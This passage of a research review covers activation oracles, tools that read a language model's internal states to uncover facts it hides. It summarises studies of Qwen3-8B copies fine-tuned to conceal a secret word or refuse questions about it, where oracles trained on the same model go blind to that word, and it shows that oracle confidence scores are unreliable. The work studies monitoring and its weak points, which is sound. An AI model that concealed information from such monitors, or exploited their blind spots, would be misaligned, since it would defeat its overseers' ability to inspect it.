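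The fine-tuned models gave inconsistent answers. They were right more than 80% of the time on open questions, such as what someone's favourite sport is, but only about 55% of the time when asked whether that sport is hockey, where guessing would score 50%. With Llama and Qwen, the oracle did better on these yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned model did. Because the model's answer depends on the form of the question, a readout can agree with the answer to one form and contradict the answer to the other. A study of agreement should therefore use several wordings and report how consistent the model's answers are across them.

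### Blind spots and false confidence

It would be natural to expect an oracle to improve if it trains on states from the very model it will inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it, and then trained an oracle on each copy's states. For the copies that had learned only to give hints, these were the rates at which different oracles named the exact word:

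- 94% for an oracle trained on the original model
- 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret word
- 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret word.

The oracles failed on the word hidden by the model they were trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on copies that had also learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

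In the affected oracles, a linear probe still identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, while the logit lens often ranked the word poorly on the same states. It seems that the word is present in the oracle's own states but doesn't reach its output. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored the most access to the word. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore it because it was in the background of every training example and rarely helped to answer a question. However, Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the fine-tuned models may be recognising the particular model instead of the word.

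Nobody has shown the same effect for an attribute such as occupation. If it exists, an oracle's failure to report a fact would be poor evidence that the fact is missing. This is less of a problem for a supervised probe, because it is explicitly trained on labels to report the attribute.

The opposite error is more common. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether an oracle's output could warn a user of this, using four oracles and 20 secret words. An oracle's stated numerical confidence was useless. In one example, the stated confidence was 100% both for the correct answer, "blue", and for a wrong word. Asking the same question 20 times and using the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence worked much better, giving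 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The best method was to list the 20 possible words and have the oracle score each one. This more than doubled accuracy in the best case, and its confidence scores best separated right answers from wrong ones. But like a probe, this method chooses from a fixed list instead of answering an open question. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. One oracle was right 6% of the time with states from the middle of the network and 41% with states from three quarters of the way up, and finding the better layer required knowing the secret words.

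Every model in that test was hiding one of the 20 words. A forced choice always returns a word from the list, so the test can't show how confident an oracle would be about a model that has no secret.
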